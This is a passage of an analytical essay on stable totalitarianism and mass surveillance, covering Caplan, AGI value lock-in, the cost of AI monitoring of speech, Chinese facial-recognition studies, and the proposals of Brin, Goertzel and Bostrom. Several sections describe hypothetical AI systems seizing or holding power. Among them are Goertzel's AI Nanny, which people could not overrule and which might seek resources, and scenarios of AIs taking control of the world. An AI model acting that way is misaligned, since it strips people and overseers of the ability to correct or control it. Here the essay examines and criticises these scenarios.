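A world government would have no freer rivals and, as Bostrom had also pointed out, people could not compare it with any. A totalitarian world state could then stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thought stagnation might even help it, because "Avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than one that requires officials to judge which changes are dangerous. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in *1984*, would be almost as stable, though any of them might liberalise and make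 the rest look bad.

Caplan expected a world government to arise by agreement or not at all. European countries had moved perhaps halfway to a regional government without conquest, and fear of terrorism, epidemics or climate change might push the rest of the world the same way. Bostrom had suggested in *What is a Singleton?* that a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI might let one country subdue the others. Caplan found this highly implausible, because modern communications would spread the discovery before its owner could exploit it. His argument resembles Hanson's about shared growth and has the same weakness, since a country that knows how something works may still lack the factories to build it.

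Caplan most stressed the risk that people might create a world government out of fear. In 2008, on the economics website Econlib, he repeated his warning that those who turn to world government to handle global risks could easily prepare the way for totalitarianism. Kurzweil had made a similar argument against Joy's plan to relinquish dangerous technologies. Caplan conceded that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil.

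### The dictator who does not age

Life extension would deal with succession more directly than any loyalty test. Caplan thought it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine could have kept them in peak condition. This possibility is awkward for transhumanists, most of whom want to end aging. Stalin wanted that too, according to podcast notes from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, and a Soviet programme was meant to make him immortal. The notes also report that Caplan saw an 80 per cent chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia. Sandberg, who has arranged to have his body frozen when he dies, disagreed.

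Even Caplan's figure falls well short of permanence. Stalin died in 1953, about 65 years before the 2018 interview, and an 80 per cent chance of staying in power that long implies about a 0.34 per cent risk of losing it each year. A ruler who never aged could still lose power through a coup, assassination or accident. If the yearly risk stayed the same, Stalin would have only about a 3 per cent chance of ruling for a thousand years.

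Historical data suggest that most dictators would gain little time in power from immortality. A reply to the post *Forever Leaders* cites an estimate that immortal dictators would rule for only four more years on average, since most lose power before they die of old age. It adds that time in office varies much more among dictators than among democratic leaders. A small average gain is compatible with the very long reigns people fear. If 98 out of 100 dictators gained nothing and the other two gained two centuries each, the average gain would be four years.

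The average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55, according to Nyrup's 2025 conference paper *The Case Against Eternal Life*. Nyrup attributes the difference to regular turnover under democratic institutions, and considers medical advances one of three possible reasons for the rise among dictators. The pattern fits Caplan's worry, but it need not mean that dictators stay in power ten years longer, since they may also be older when they take over.

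A ruler who does not age would also give deputies a stronger reason to attempt a coup, because they could no longer expect to inherit power by waiting. Term limits are the obvious remedy in a democracy, but a ruler who can abolish elections can also abolish term limits.

Caplan did not think any of this justified holding back medicine. He called it madness to make everyone die of old age to avoid a small risk of being murdered by the secret police in a thousand years. His general rule was to let individuals use new technology freely and watch closely what governments do with it.

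### Caplan's odds

Economists like to put numbers on risks, and Caplan estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand:

- 5 per cent, given everything he knew in 2008.
- 3 per cent, if genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate and parents are free to use it as they like.
- 10 per cent, if the same screening exists under extensive government regulation.
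- 0.1 per cent, if the number of independent countries does not fall.
- 25 per cent, if that number falls to one.

He admitted to "complexity and guesswork" and offered the figures mainly to make disagreements clearer. None of his conditions concerns AI, and he gave politics more weight than technology. In his estimates, the risk changes by a factor of about three depending on who controls genetic screening, and by a factor of 250 depending on the number of countries.

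The figures also conflict with his own text. The overall risk must be at least a quarter of the chance of world government, so an overall risk of 5 per cent implies that this chance is at most 20 per cent. Yet he wrote that over a few centuries world government "seems likely to gradually emerge". If "likely" means 60 per cent, the overall risk is at least 15 per cent. He may have been more worried about world government than his 5 per cent estimate suggests, or he may have used "likely" loosely.

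Others find even 5 per cent too high. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by 80,000 Hours, ranks the problem somewhat below the organisation's highest priorities because it would take several unlikely steps. A regime would have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself. If there were three such steps, each with a one-in-five chance, the chance of all three would be 0.8 per cent. But success at one step may make the next easier. A regime that already dominated much of the world might have an even chance at each of the other two steps, which would bring the overall chance back to 5 per cent.

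A small probability matters more when the outcome would be worse. Caplan suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* refers readers to the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* treats an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe.

### Keeping a regime's goals without people

Caplan's regime would still consist of people, and people change their minds. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) considered a regime that did not need people. They argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, would make it technically possible to preserve a set of goals perfectly. Institutions built on AGI could then pursue those goals competently for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. *What is lock-in?* reports Riedel's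 definition, under which values are locked in if they belong to an AGI singleton and do not change over time.

The argument begins with the fact that computers can copy a file exactly and repair it, whereas teachers pass on a doctrine imperfectly. Suppose a regime keeps three copies of its goals in different places, and each binary digit in each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption every year. Once a year the system compares the copies and keeps the majority version. A digit goes wrong only if it is corrupted in at least two copies in the same year, which has a chance of about 3 × (1/1,000)², or three in a million. With nine copies, a file of a billion digits would have one uncorrected error in about eight thousand years, and more copies would extend that almost without limit.

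This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A fault in the software that compares the copies, or an engineer who alters that software, could corrupt them all at once. That makes the people with access to the software the weak point, at least until machines maintain it.

Even a perfectly preserved text can be unclear, because the founders of a regime in 2100 could not foresee every problem of the year 5000. Officials usually settle such questions in ways that suit themselves. An AGI that understood the founders well might answer as they would have. If uploading were possible, the regime could store a copy of its founder and consult it. The copy might learn something that made it more merciful, as Khrushchev did, but the machines could restart it from the original file whenever that happened.

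Finally, AGI systems that shared the regime's goals could enforce its rule. They could run its police, factories and army, so there would be no soldiers to change sides and no heirs to educate. They could test one another for changes in their goals and replace any that failed. A freer neighbouring country would not weaken their support for the regime, because their goal would be to keep the party in power. The three weaknesses Caplan identified would then disappear, provided that the regime could also defeat every outside enemy.

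The argument is about what would be feasible, and it depends on the regime solving alignment. If the machines' goals differ even slightly from the ruler's, he may lock in a world that has no place for him. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need an average yearly risk of collapse below one in a million, and no institution in history has demonstrated such reliability. Holden Karnofsky finds lock-in plausible, but in his Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* he chose it as one of the weakest points in his own case about the future. He called his earlier treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and lock-in* is much more thorough, but nobody can test whether a regime would last a million years.

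### What it would cost to read everything

A dictator can spy on his people without AGI. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly 180,000 informers in a population of about 16.4 million. That is about one staff member for every 180 people, or one for every 60 if informers are included. Even with that many people, the Stasi missed most of what East Germans said.

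East Germany could not have listened to everything its people said. A person speaks roughly 16,000 words a day, which takes nearly two hours at an ordinary pace, so a listener working an eight-hour shift could cover only four or five people. The country would have needed about 3.6 million listeners on duty every day, more than a fifth of its population.

A language model can read the same words cheaply. Models process text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word, so 16,000 words a day is about 21,000 tokens, or 7.7 million a year. *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives an October 2024 price of $0.07 per million tokens for output at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. At that price, reading one person's words costs about $0.54 a year. Prices vary greatly between models, and a police force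 might want a much better model, so the table also shows two higher prices.

| Price per million tokens | Per person a year | East Germany's population | A country of 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.07 | $0.54 | $9 million | $750 million |
| $1 | $7.67 | $126 million | $10.7 billion |
| $10 | $76.65 | $1.3 billion | $107 billion |

At the lowest price, reading everything East Germans said would cost less than $100 a year per Stasi officer. At the highest price, a large country might hesitate to monitor everyone, but it could monitor two million officials for about $150 million. The closet sceptics who worried Caplan are a small group, so a regime can afford to use its best AI reader on them.

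These sums cover only reading, not the microphones or hacked phones needed to collect the speech, the software to transcribe it, or the police to act on the results. They also leave out mistakes, and there could be many. Suppose one East German in 10,000 was plotting something, and a system caught 99 per cent of plotters while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 1,600 plotters and 164,000 innocent people. That list would be nearly useless to a democratic police force, but a dictator might not mind, because arresting innocent people also frightens the rest. He would still need enough officers to arrest them.

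### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best measurements of whether such technology works come from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition, which lets police identify people on camera. They combined 9,267 news reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts, and identified 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial-recognition AI. In one of these contracts, from August 2018, a city's police department ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

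When a prefecture, an area roughly the size of a large county, had unusually high unrest in one quarter, its police signed more AI contracts in the next and also bought more high-resolution cameras. The increase came mostly after the unrest, which suggests that officials were reacting to it.

It is harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because places with more unrest also buy more AI, so a simple comparison might make AI look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which the police cannot control. When protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people protest locally. The researchers identified weather that usually goes with unrest and checked whether it had less effect where the police already owned more AI.

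The effect of such weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller where the police had one standard deviation more AI, a fairly typical difference between places. It was about half as large where they had more of both AI and cameras. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, presumably because the police don't have time to watch all the footage. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies did not reduce unrest either, which counts against the idea that well-run places simply buy more technology and have fewer protests.

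The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis the usual margin of error runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. Unlike the weather, the amount of AI was under human control, so some unmeasured difference between prefectures could explain part of the result. Even so, this is much better evidence than stories about individual arrests.

Two other findings bear on Caplan's argument. Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. A ruler therefore depends less on patrol officers who might disobey, but still needs them. The firms also became more inventive. Within two years of a first contract from police in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly 49 per cent, and many were for commercial customers.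 These firms were also more likely to start exporting.

Caplan thought that a totalitarian state would stagnate unless it learned from freer ones. In this field, however, state spending on repression seems to have funded innovation. Beraja and colleagues could not tell whether the contracts drew talent away from other kinds of AI or other sciences. They also cautioned that China's stability does not yet depend mainly on AI, and that the cycle they describe is not inevitable, because entrepreneurs who fear that the state will seize their firms may stop inventing.

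Police in Xinjiang, the western region where many Uyghurs live, went much further than police in the average prefecture. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the phone app that officers there used with a central database. The app directed them to investigate people for lawful behaviour such as using a lot of electricity, avoiding the front door or seldom talking to neighbours. The *China Cables*, official documents published the same year by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, show that the system listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to the camps they called "education and training".

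These records are strong evidence that data systems can help a state detain people on an enormous scale with very little proof against them, but weaker evidence that machines can replace the people who do the detaining. Xinjiang also recruited huge numbers of police, built checkpoints and sent officials to stay in people's homes. The police and officials used software to decide where to look, but the state still relied on their willingness to go.

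None of this evidence can show that a regime will be permanent. Suppose a government has a 2 per cent chance of falling each year, and so an expected life of 50 years. If AI cut that risk by a quarter, as it cut the effect of the weather on local unrest, the expected life would rise to 67 years. If AI cut the risk by half, it would rise to 100. These figures probably overstate the effect, because most local protests don't threaten the state. Maoism ended because of a change of leader, not street protests. China had the same leader throughout the years that Beraja and colleagues studied, so their results can't show how AI affects that kind of change.

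### Bad news, rivals and evasion

Dictators often make terrible mistakes because officials are afraid to correct them when a warning of disaster can look like disloyalty. Caplan gave the example of Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Critics of the idea of permanent tyranny can reasonably expect such mistakes to accumulate until one brings down the regime.

AI surveillance of everyone's conversations could reveal a food shortage that local officials had concealed, but people who know they are being monitored will pretend that the harvest was good. The officials who run the system might also be too frightened to pass on any truth it uncovered. Secret monitoring would give better information, but a regime that wants people to be afraid has to let them know they are being monitored.

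Caplan's own reply was that ignorance does less harm to a regime that has no rivals. He also noted that totalitarian states are good at tasks that need only force and resources. Stalin, for example, got an atomic bomb very quickly by making it the first priority of the Soviet economy. But some mistakes are fatal even without a rival. If a world government punished the doctors who reported a new plague, both the government and its subjects might not survive. Caplan thought totalitarianism makes other catastrophic risks worse for this reason.

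Splits among the rulers are a more serious obstacle. Whoever runs the surveillance system learns everyone's secrets, including the dictator's. After Stalin's death in 1953, his colleagues arrested and executed Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police for years, in large part because they feared him. Ministers have good reason to resist a system that reads their messages. A dictator who is already strong could impose it anyway. He could also hand it to an AI that obeyed only him, but he would then have to trust the engineers who built the AI.

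People can also evade surveillance by leaving their phones at home, talking in the woods or using harmless words for dangerous things, but this helps less when more people have to do it. Suppose every attempt to recruit someone has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the whole group. A plot of ten people needs nine recruitments and has about a 91 per cent chance of staying secret. A movement of a thousand needs 999, and its chance is about one in 23,000.

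This kind of surveillance is therefore much better at preventing revolutions than palace coups. The ten plotters in a coup might be generals who have known one another since military school and never need to write anything down. To stop them, a dictator would have to watch his most powerful supporters as closely as everyone else, and those supporters could remove him before the system was ready.

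## Whether surveillance is the danger or the safeguard, 1998 to 2026

Transhumanists disagree about universal surveillance because the cameras and software that could help a dictator find his opponents could also find someone growing a deadly virus in a garage. Some fear it could lead to permanent tyranny, while others think people may not survive a Singularity without it. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), Brin argued that cameras would spread whether or not people wanted them, and that what mattered was who could look through them.

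### Brin's two cities

The book's first chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, describes two cities of the near future, both with cameras on every lamp post and almost no street crime. In one city, only the police can view the footage, while in the other, anyone can view any public camera on a wristwatch, including those in the police station and the camera control room. Homes there stay private. A woman walking home checks that nobody is waiting around the next corner, and an officer arrests a shoplifter politely because thousands of people may be watching.

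Brin thought laws against cameras would fail because cameras were becoming small and cheap. By the end of 1997, the price of a disguised camera had fallen from $2,500 to $399. He repeated the novelist Robert Heinlein's prediction that privacy laws would mainly "make the bugs smaller". The people of the first city might even believe their government had removed its cameras when it had only hidden them better.

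He also argued that openness can protect privacy. Diners in a restaurant seldom stare at one another, partly because others would notice. If a law put paper screens between the tables, a peeper could poke a hole in one and stare unseen.

Brin may have dismissed the law too quickly. A ban can't eliminate every hidden camera, but it can stop the police from using the footage in court or openly building a national database of faces. He also relied on remarkable crime figures, including a fall to one-seventieth of the former level near cameras in the English town of King's Lynn. Scientific American later described the evidence that such monitoring reduces street crime as thin at best. This doesn't refute his forecast, because people may keep buying cameras that don't work well, but they would then be giving up privacy for less safety than he suggested.

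A deeper problem comes from one of his own arguments. He warned that ordinary people would lose any contest between hidden cameras and devices to detect them, because the rich, the police and a skilled elite "will always have an advantage". This is a good reason not to rely on hiding, but the same groups would also have an advantage if everyone watched everyone else. The police in the second city could connect most of their cameras to the public network and secretly run the rest from another control room, which citizens would not know to inspect.

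### When only one side can search the footage

Sousveillance works best when a witness already knows where to look. In May 2020 a 17-year-old in Minneapolis filmed a police officer kneeling on George Floyd's neck. The police first described the death as a medical incident, but a jury convicted the officer of murder the next year. The witness needed only a phone, but the video would have had much less effect without a free press and an independent court.

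Finding wrongdoing that nobody has noticed is much harder. Suppose a city has 10,000 public cameras, which record 240,000 hours of video a day. If a thousand volunteers each watched for two hours, they would see less than 1 per cent of it. A police force with the right software could search all of it for one face. The study of Chinese prefectures by Beraja and colleagues found that cameras without AI had no detectable effect on unrest. If the police gain so little from footage they cannot analyse, citizens who have the same footage but no software will probably gain little too.

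Cheap AI could reduce this disadvantage. Much of what outsiders know about Chinese surveillance comes from people who analysed public contracts, reverse-engineered a police app or read leaked documents, but these researchers had no power to dismiss an official or close a camp.

In *Privacy and Power* (2008), the security expert Bruce Schneier criticised Brin's book, arguing that open-government laws foster liberty while surveillance of everyone fosters control. Equal access to information does not give people equal power to use it. If a policeman and a driver learn each other's home addresses, the policeman can return with a warrant, while the driver can at most write a letter of complaint.

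Information helps people most when they are also able to act. Brin recalls on *DAVID BRIN's transparency page* that ordinary citizens armed mainly with information were the most effective defenders on 11 September 2001. Passengers on one hijacked plane learned by telephone what had happened to the other planes and attacked the hijackers. They outnumbered the hijackers and were in the same cabin, unlike citizens who discover a crime by a distant ministry with its own police.

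In an interview with Gizmodo, Brin accepted much of this. When the interviewer objected that companies and armed forces were becoming more secretive than ever, Brin replied that nothing would stop elites from watching, but that people could become determined to watch them in return, even though "it won't be equal". He argued that if citizens protected whistle-blowers, conspiracies would have to stay small, because the plotters could trust only a few helpers at a time.

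A government plot that needs a thousand officials is as likely to leak as a revolutionary movement of that size. But if machines replaced clerks and policemen, as Drexler imagined, a conspiracy would need fewer people, perhaps ten officials instead of a thousand.

Brin also knew that good rules are not enough. He noted that nearly every new nation in Latin America copied the checks and balances of the United States constitution in the early nineteenth century, but that none stayed consistently free. He credited North America's success to its people's habit of distrusting authority. A legal right to view the control room would likewise protect a city only if enough people used it and officials feared what those people might find.

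### Vinge's ubiquitous law enforcement

Vinge imagined surveillance without public access in his novel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999). Its heroes are interstellar traders who have seen many civilisations rise and collapse. To them, one familiar way for a society to go wrong is "ubiquitous law enforcement", in which a government uses computers everywhere to watch and control its people.

The novel's villains, the Emergents, also have a way to handle too much footage. They infect skilled people with an illness that makes them obsessed with a single task, and have some of them monitor everybody else. These slaves resemble the single-minded workers Vinge had feared in 1993. A dictator with modern AI would not need slaves to do this monitoring.

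However, the Emergents' system depends on a network of tiny sensors, and one of their captives knows a secret way into the network. He uses it to hide his activities and plan a revolt. Real surveillance systems are also vulnerable to people who understand them better than their owners do, but outside a novel, such a person may not be in the right place.

Neither Brin's story nor Vinge's is evidence about what would really happen. In *EIV. Truths to Power* (2005), a blogger complained that Brin's fables make his recommendations seem less threatening. Vinge's plot makes surveillance seem more threatening. Brin chose to let the public see everything and Vinge chose to let it see nothing, but a real city is likely to fall between the two.

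### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and transhumanist, proposed that an AI should carry out the surveillance. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he agreed with Kurzweil that nobody could stop technology from advancing. But he doubted that slow-moving governments could enforce the limited bans Kurzweil favoured, and he expected small groups to become capable of more and more damage with less money and skill. Nobody knew how to build a vastly superhuman machine that would stay friendly as it improved itself, and he thought a more limited one might protect people for a while as they worked on that problem.

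The AI Nanny would be smarter than people and would control a huge force of robots. It would also have access to surveillance systems all over the world. Goertzel cited Brin's book as evidence that the necessary cameras were coming, though Brin had wanted citizens to watch through them. The machine would work to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would prevent anyone from developing technology that threatened its mission. Its design would include several safeguards:

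- It would have a strong inhibition against changing its goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence.
- It would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- It would avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
- It would listen to thoughtful people who suggested that it was misinterpreting its goals.

Goertzel called this machine only mildly superhuman, but he suggested it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. People could not enforce the safeguards from outside, just as chimpanzees in a zoo cannot make their keepers follow rules. The safeguards would work only as long as the machine continued to obey them.

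It would also have to understand them correctly. Alignment Forum's *Nanny AI* reports an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that building a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully friendly AI. Goertzel thought the nanny would be much easier to build because it would not have to preserve its goals through repeated redesigns of its own mind. He was probably right that this removes one very hard problem, but the nanny's makers would still have to specify what it should protect and might have only one chance to get it right.

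Other critics expected the AI nanny to seek power for itself. Goertzel replied that greed is a feature of human psychology, and that a machine would seek more resources mainly if it had rivals. But the calculating machine in Bostrom's example had no rivals and still sought the whole solar system. A machine told to end all disease could have similar reasons to acquire resources.

The safeguard about majorities would not protect minorities. If nine people in ten wanted to suppress an unpopular religion, the safeguard would give the nanny no reason to refuse. A machine that ran the world's schools and robots could also influence what the majority opposed.

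Goertzel admitted that the people who built the nanny might secretly program it to obey them alone, but he thought they would be afraid to, because anyone who suspected them might capture and torture them for the password. That threat would be much weaker once the nanny was running, since the builders would have the world's most powerful machine to protect them. His better suggestion was to develop the nanny through an open, international and democratic process.

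The time limit is doubtful as well. Goertzel suggested running the nanny for another couple of centuries if people still could not launch a safe Singularity after the first 200 years. Governments often renew temporary powers this way. Egypt's state of emergency, declared in 1981, stayed in force until 2012. In his academic paper on the proposal, Goertzel (2012) also mentioned a version of the nanny that would prevent a Singularity forever, although in 2011 he had called a permanent limit on new technology undesirable.

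He imagined a reader asking what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw just after the launch, and answered "Oops." He called the whole idea odious and argued only that it might be better than the alternatives. Whether it would be depends on the yearly chance of a terminal disaster in an unguarded world, which nobody knows. If that chance were 0.5 per cent, the risk over 200 years would be about 63 per cent, and even a nanny with a 30 per cent chance of going disastrously wrong would be an improvement. At 0.05 per cent a year, the total would be less than 10 per cent, and the same nanny would be far more dangerous than having none.

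### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thought they had so far avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

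An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Before the 1930s, nobody knew that a bomb would need such materials. Bostrom imagined a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A government could ban physics, but the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. It could also try to confiscate all the glass and batteries, but it would have to search everyone's home.

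His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he meant that states cannot reliably stop every small group from breaking the law, that no world authority can make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and that people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defined devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He did not claim that the hypothesis was true, but thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it was false.

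Bostrom described four kinds of vulnerability:

- **Type 1:** Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it, as with the homemade nuclear bomb.
- **Type 2a:** Powerful actors gain strong incentives to cause mass destruction. For instance, a new way to track submarines might let a nuclear state strike first without fear of retaliation.
- **Type 2b:** A great many people have reasons to do slight damage that adds up to a catastrophe, as in a much worse version of global warming.
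- **Type 0:** A technology carries a hidden risk, and people who mean no harm destroy civilisation by accident.

The Type 0 danger is easiest to see in the history of nuclear tests. Scientists on the Manhattan Project calculated that an atomic explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. But in 1954, American scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb test would produce an explosion of 6 megatons, and it produced 15 because of a reaction they had overlooked in one ingredient. If the earlier calculation had contained an equally simple mistake, everyone might have died in 1945.

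Universal surveillance would help mainly against Type 1. Bostrom thought some form of global governance was needed to address the incentives facing powerful states, and that stronger police powers at home might make wars between states worse.

He expected little from reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. Halving it might cut the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be. One attacker might be able to kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive, a range of nearly four orders of magnitude. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the full number could cause it but half could not. A factor of two is about 0.3 orders of magnitude, so if each order of magnitude in the range is equally likely, halving changes the result in about 0.3/4, or 7.5 per cent, of cases.

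### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom's best-known illustration is a "high-tech panopticon", named after a design for a prison in which a guard can see every inmate. In it, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that continuously upload what they record. AI examines the wearer's hand movements and surroundings. If it finds something suspicious, it sends the recording to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer, send a drone or call the police. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and people check the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how a government might use such a system.

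He suggested that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the world for less than 1 per cent of global output. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year, which was about 1.2 per cent of world output at market exchange rates and less than 1 per cent only after adjusting for lower prices in poor countries. He gave the $140 as an example of an affordable price, not an estimate of what the system would cost. In April 2019 an email to the Extropians' list, titled *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, quoted an article that mistook the $140 for the price of each tag and called the proposals "chilling".

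The system would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, that is more than 8,000. If any one of them could destroy civilisation, a system that stopped 99.9 per cent would still miss at least eight. It could therefore exempt nobody, including the freedom officers and the rulers. But rulers would be tempted to exempt themselves, which would make the system less safe and more like Brin's first city.

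Bostrom acknowledged that surveillance could help despots prevent rebellions and could let an intolerant majority force its views on everyone else. People who thought that everything they said was on record might become timid and conventional. A world government, as he had warned before, could entrench a bad ideology because it would have no rivals.

Like Drexler, Bostrom saw that AI police and robot workers might let rulers kill much of their own population. But he thought rulers would often have less motive to do so, because the police could keep them in power anyway and automation would make it cheap to support everybody. The people they supported would still be no better able to remove them.

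In his most difficult argument, Bostrom considered building the surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it unused, because building it would take years and the warning before a disaster might last only days or hours. For example, a blogger might explain how to misuse a new biological discovery on the morning it appeared. He conceded that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would carry a risk even if nobody intended to use it. Designers might reduce the risk by requiring several independent parties to approve each use, though a government that could arrest those parties might get their approval anyway.

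He added that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. This is plausible, since the United States began its warrantless eavesdropping within weeks of the attacks of September 2001. But the careful project would also give the next frightened government a finished system whose safeguards it could remove.

Bostrom did not say whether the benefits would outweigh these dangers. He wrote that the hypothesis is a reason for more surveillance and global governance, but that other strong reasons also count. In an exchange attached to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of his argument, a reader objected that Bostrom had not offered a cure-all, and the critic admitted to being "a little sloppy" on the point.

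Other replies challenge the hypothesis itself. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* includes the objection that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This objection matters if devastation requires hundreds of separate attacks, but much less if one is enough. Hanson observed in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that Bostrom has long tended to point out future problems that more governance could help with. Governance also causes problems, but Bostrom wrote that he would say almost nothing about them because they were already well known.

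### Thiel's fear of the protector

Peter Thiel, an investor who has funded research on aging and was an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute, sees the offer of protection as the danger. He gave four private lectures about the Antichrist in San Francisco in 2025. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) found them surprisingly libertarian and said they warned about government overreach and a one-world state.

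Thiel's Antichrist does not seem evil. Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures* (2025) quotes his speculation that such a figure would win power by talking about existential risk "nonstop". Frightened people would accept a world authority that promised peace and safety. Joe Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* quotes Thiel's view that one-world governance is the default political solution to all these risks. *EA as Antichrist* summarizes Thiel as expecting the resulting state to stagnate and seeing AI as the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. On this view, people who want to restrain AI would be helping to create that state.

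The political part of this argument does not depend on the Bible, and Caplan gave much the same warning in 2008. Thiel also accepts that catastrophe is a real danger, so he can't dismiss existential risk as a mere pretext. Fortune (2026) reports that he describes a choice between a one-world state and a collapse like Armageddon, and that he considers both possible.

History only partly supports his fear. People have dreaded nuclear war since 1945 but have not created a world government. Bostrom used the same history to argue that countries cooperate too little, since decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. Fear has more often increased the powers of individual governments, as it did in the United States after 2001. A frightened public may therefore be more likely to get a national surveillance state than a global one.

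Thiel's business interests are relevant here because he co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis systems to governments. *Fortune*'s 2025 article reported that recent contracts with the Trump administration had extended Palantir's reach across federal agencies and raised concerns about political targeting. A tyrant who wanted to combine tax, travel and medical records would need this kind of software. In a *New York Times* interview in June 2025, the journalist Ross Douthat suggested that the Antichrist might use the tools Thiel was building. Thiel replied that he did not think that was what he was doing. Palantir has long maintained that its customers control their own data and that its software can limit and record who sees it. Such records are useful if someone independent of the customer can inspect them.

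Thiel could be right about world government even if his own company were dangerous. He could also argue that surveillance software is less harmful in a world of many countries, because people can still leave and rival states can still expose abuses. But Bostrom pointed out that global control could arise without a treaty, if one superpower became dominant enough to impose it on the rest. A company that sells its best software to the strongest government may make that easier.

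After Thiel set out the argument in the magazine *First Things*, Fortune (2026) made the related objection that his Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him. Thiel's interest in avoiding regulation is a reason to examine his argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it.

### What each position would risk

Suppose a biologist at a small university finds that ordinary equipment can make a virus capable of killing a billion people. Under Brin's proposal, the public could watch both the laboratory and the officials who inspect it, but people would give up much of their privacy. A camera that lets everyone check the biologist's work might also let someone copy the method.

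Goertzel's AI nanny could stop the work at once. If it also mistakenly stopped the search for a vaccine, people could ask it to reconsider but could not overrule it. Goertzel accepted that risk because he thought human governments would react too slowly.

A government with Bostrom's standby surveillance system could switch it on and look for anyone who tried to make the virus. But it would have to trust every later government not to use the system against critics. Bostrom thought this risk might be worth accepting, but left the decision open.

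Thiel would refuse to create a world authority with the power to inspect every laboratory. National police forces could still search for the virus, perhaps with Palantir's software, but some country might lack competent police or want the virus for itself. Thiel would therefore accept a greater chance of catastrophe to avoid a government that nobody could escape.

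## Scenarios of rule by a few people or by machines, 2022 to 2026

David Wood thinks ordinary people could lose power twice, first to the owners of advanced AI and then to the AI itself. Unlike most researchers who have written about such scenarios, he publicly calls himself a transhumanist, as he does in Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism*. He is also a singularitarian, by which he means he wants people to know that AIs could take control of the world within a few decades. But he rejects longtermism, the belief that the needs of vast numbers of future people can outweigh the needs of people alive now, and he fears catastrophe mainly because of what it would do to the living.

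### Oligarchs first, then machines

In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, a chapter of his book *The Singularity Principles* (2022), Wood argued that AGI could be wonderful or disastrous, and that its first owner might win everything. The second and third strongest members of a group can sometimes restrain the strongest. But human intelligence has put the fate of every other species in human hands, and those species have no way to combine against humans. Wood thought a company with the first AGI might become the richest in the world, and an army that used it first might force all others to surrender, as Japan surrendered in 1945 under the threat of more atomic bombs.

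The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to take over the world. The winner of a race to advanced AI therefore needs the will to take over as well as the means, much as Sandberg argued in 1998.

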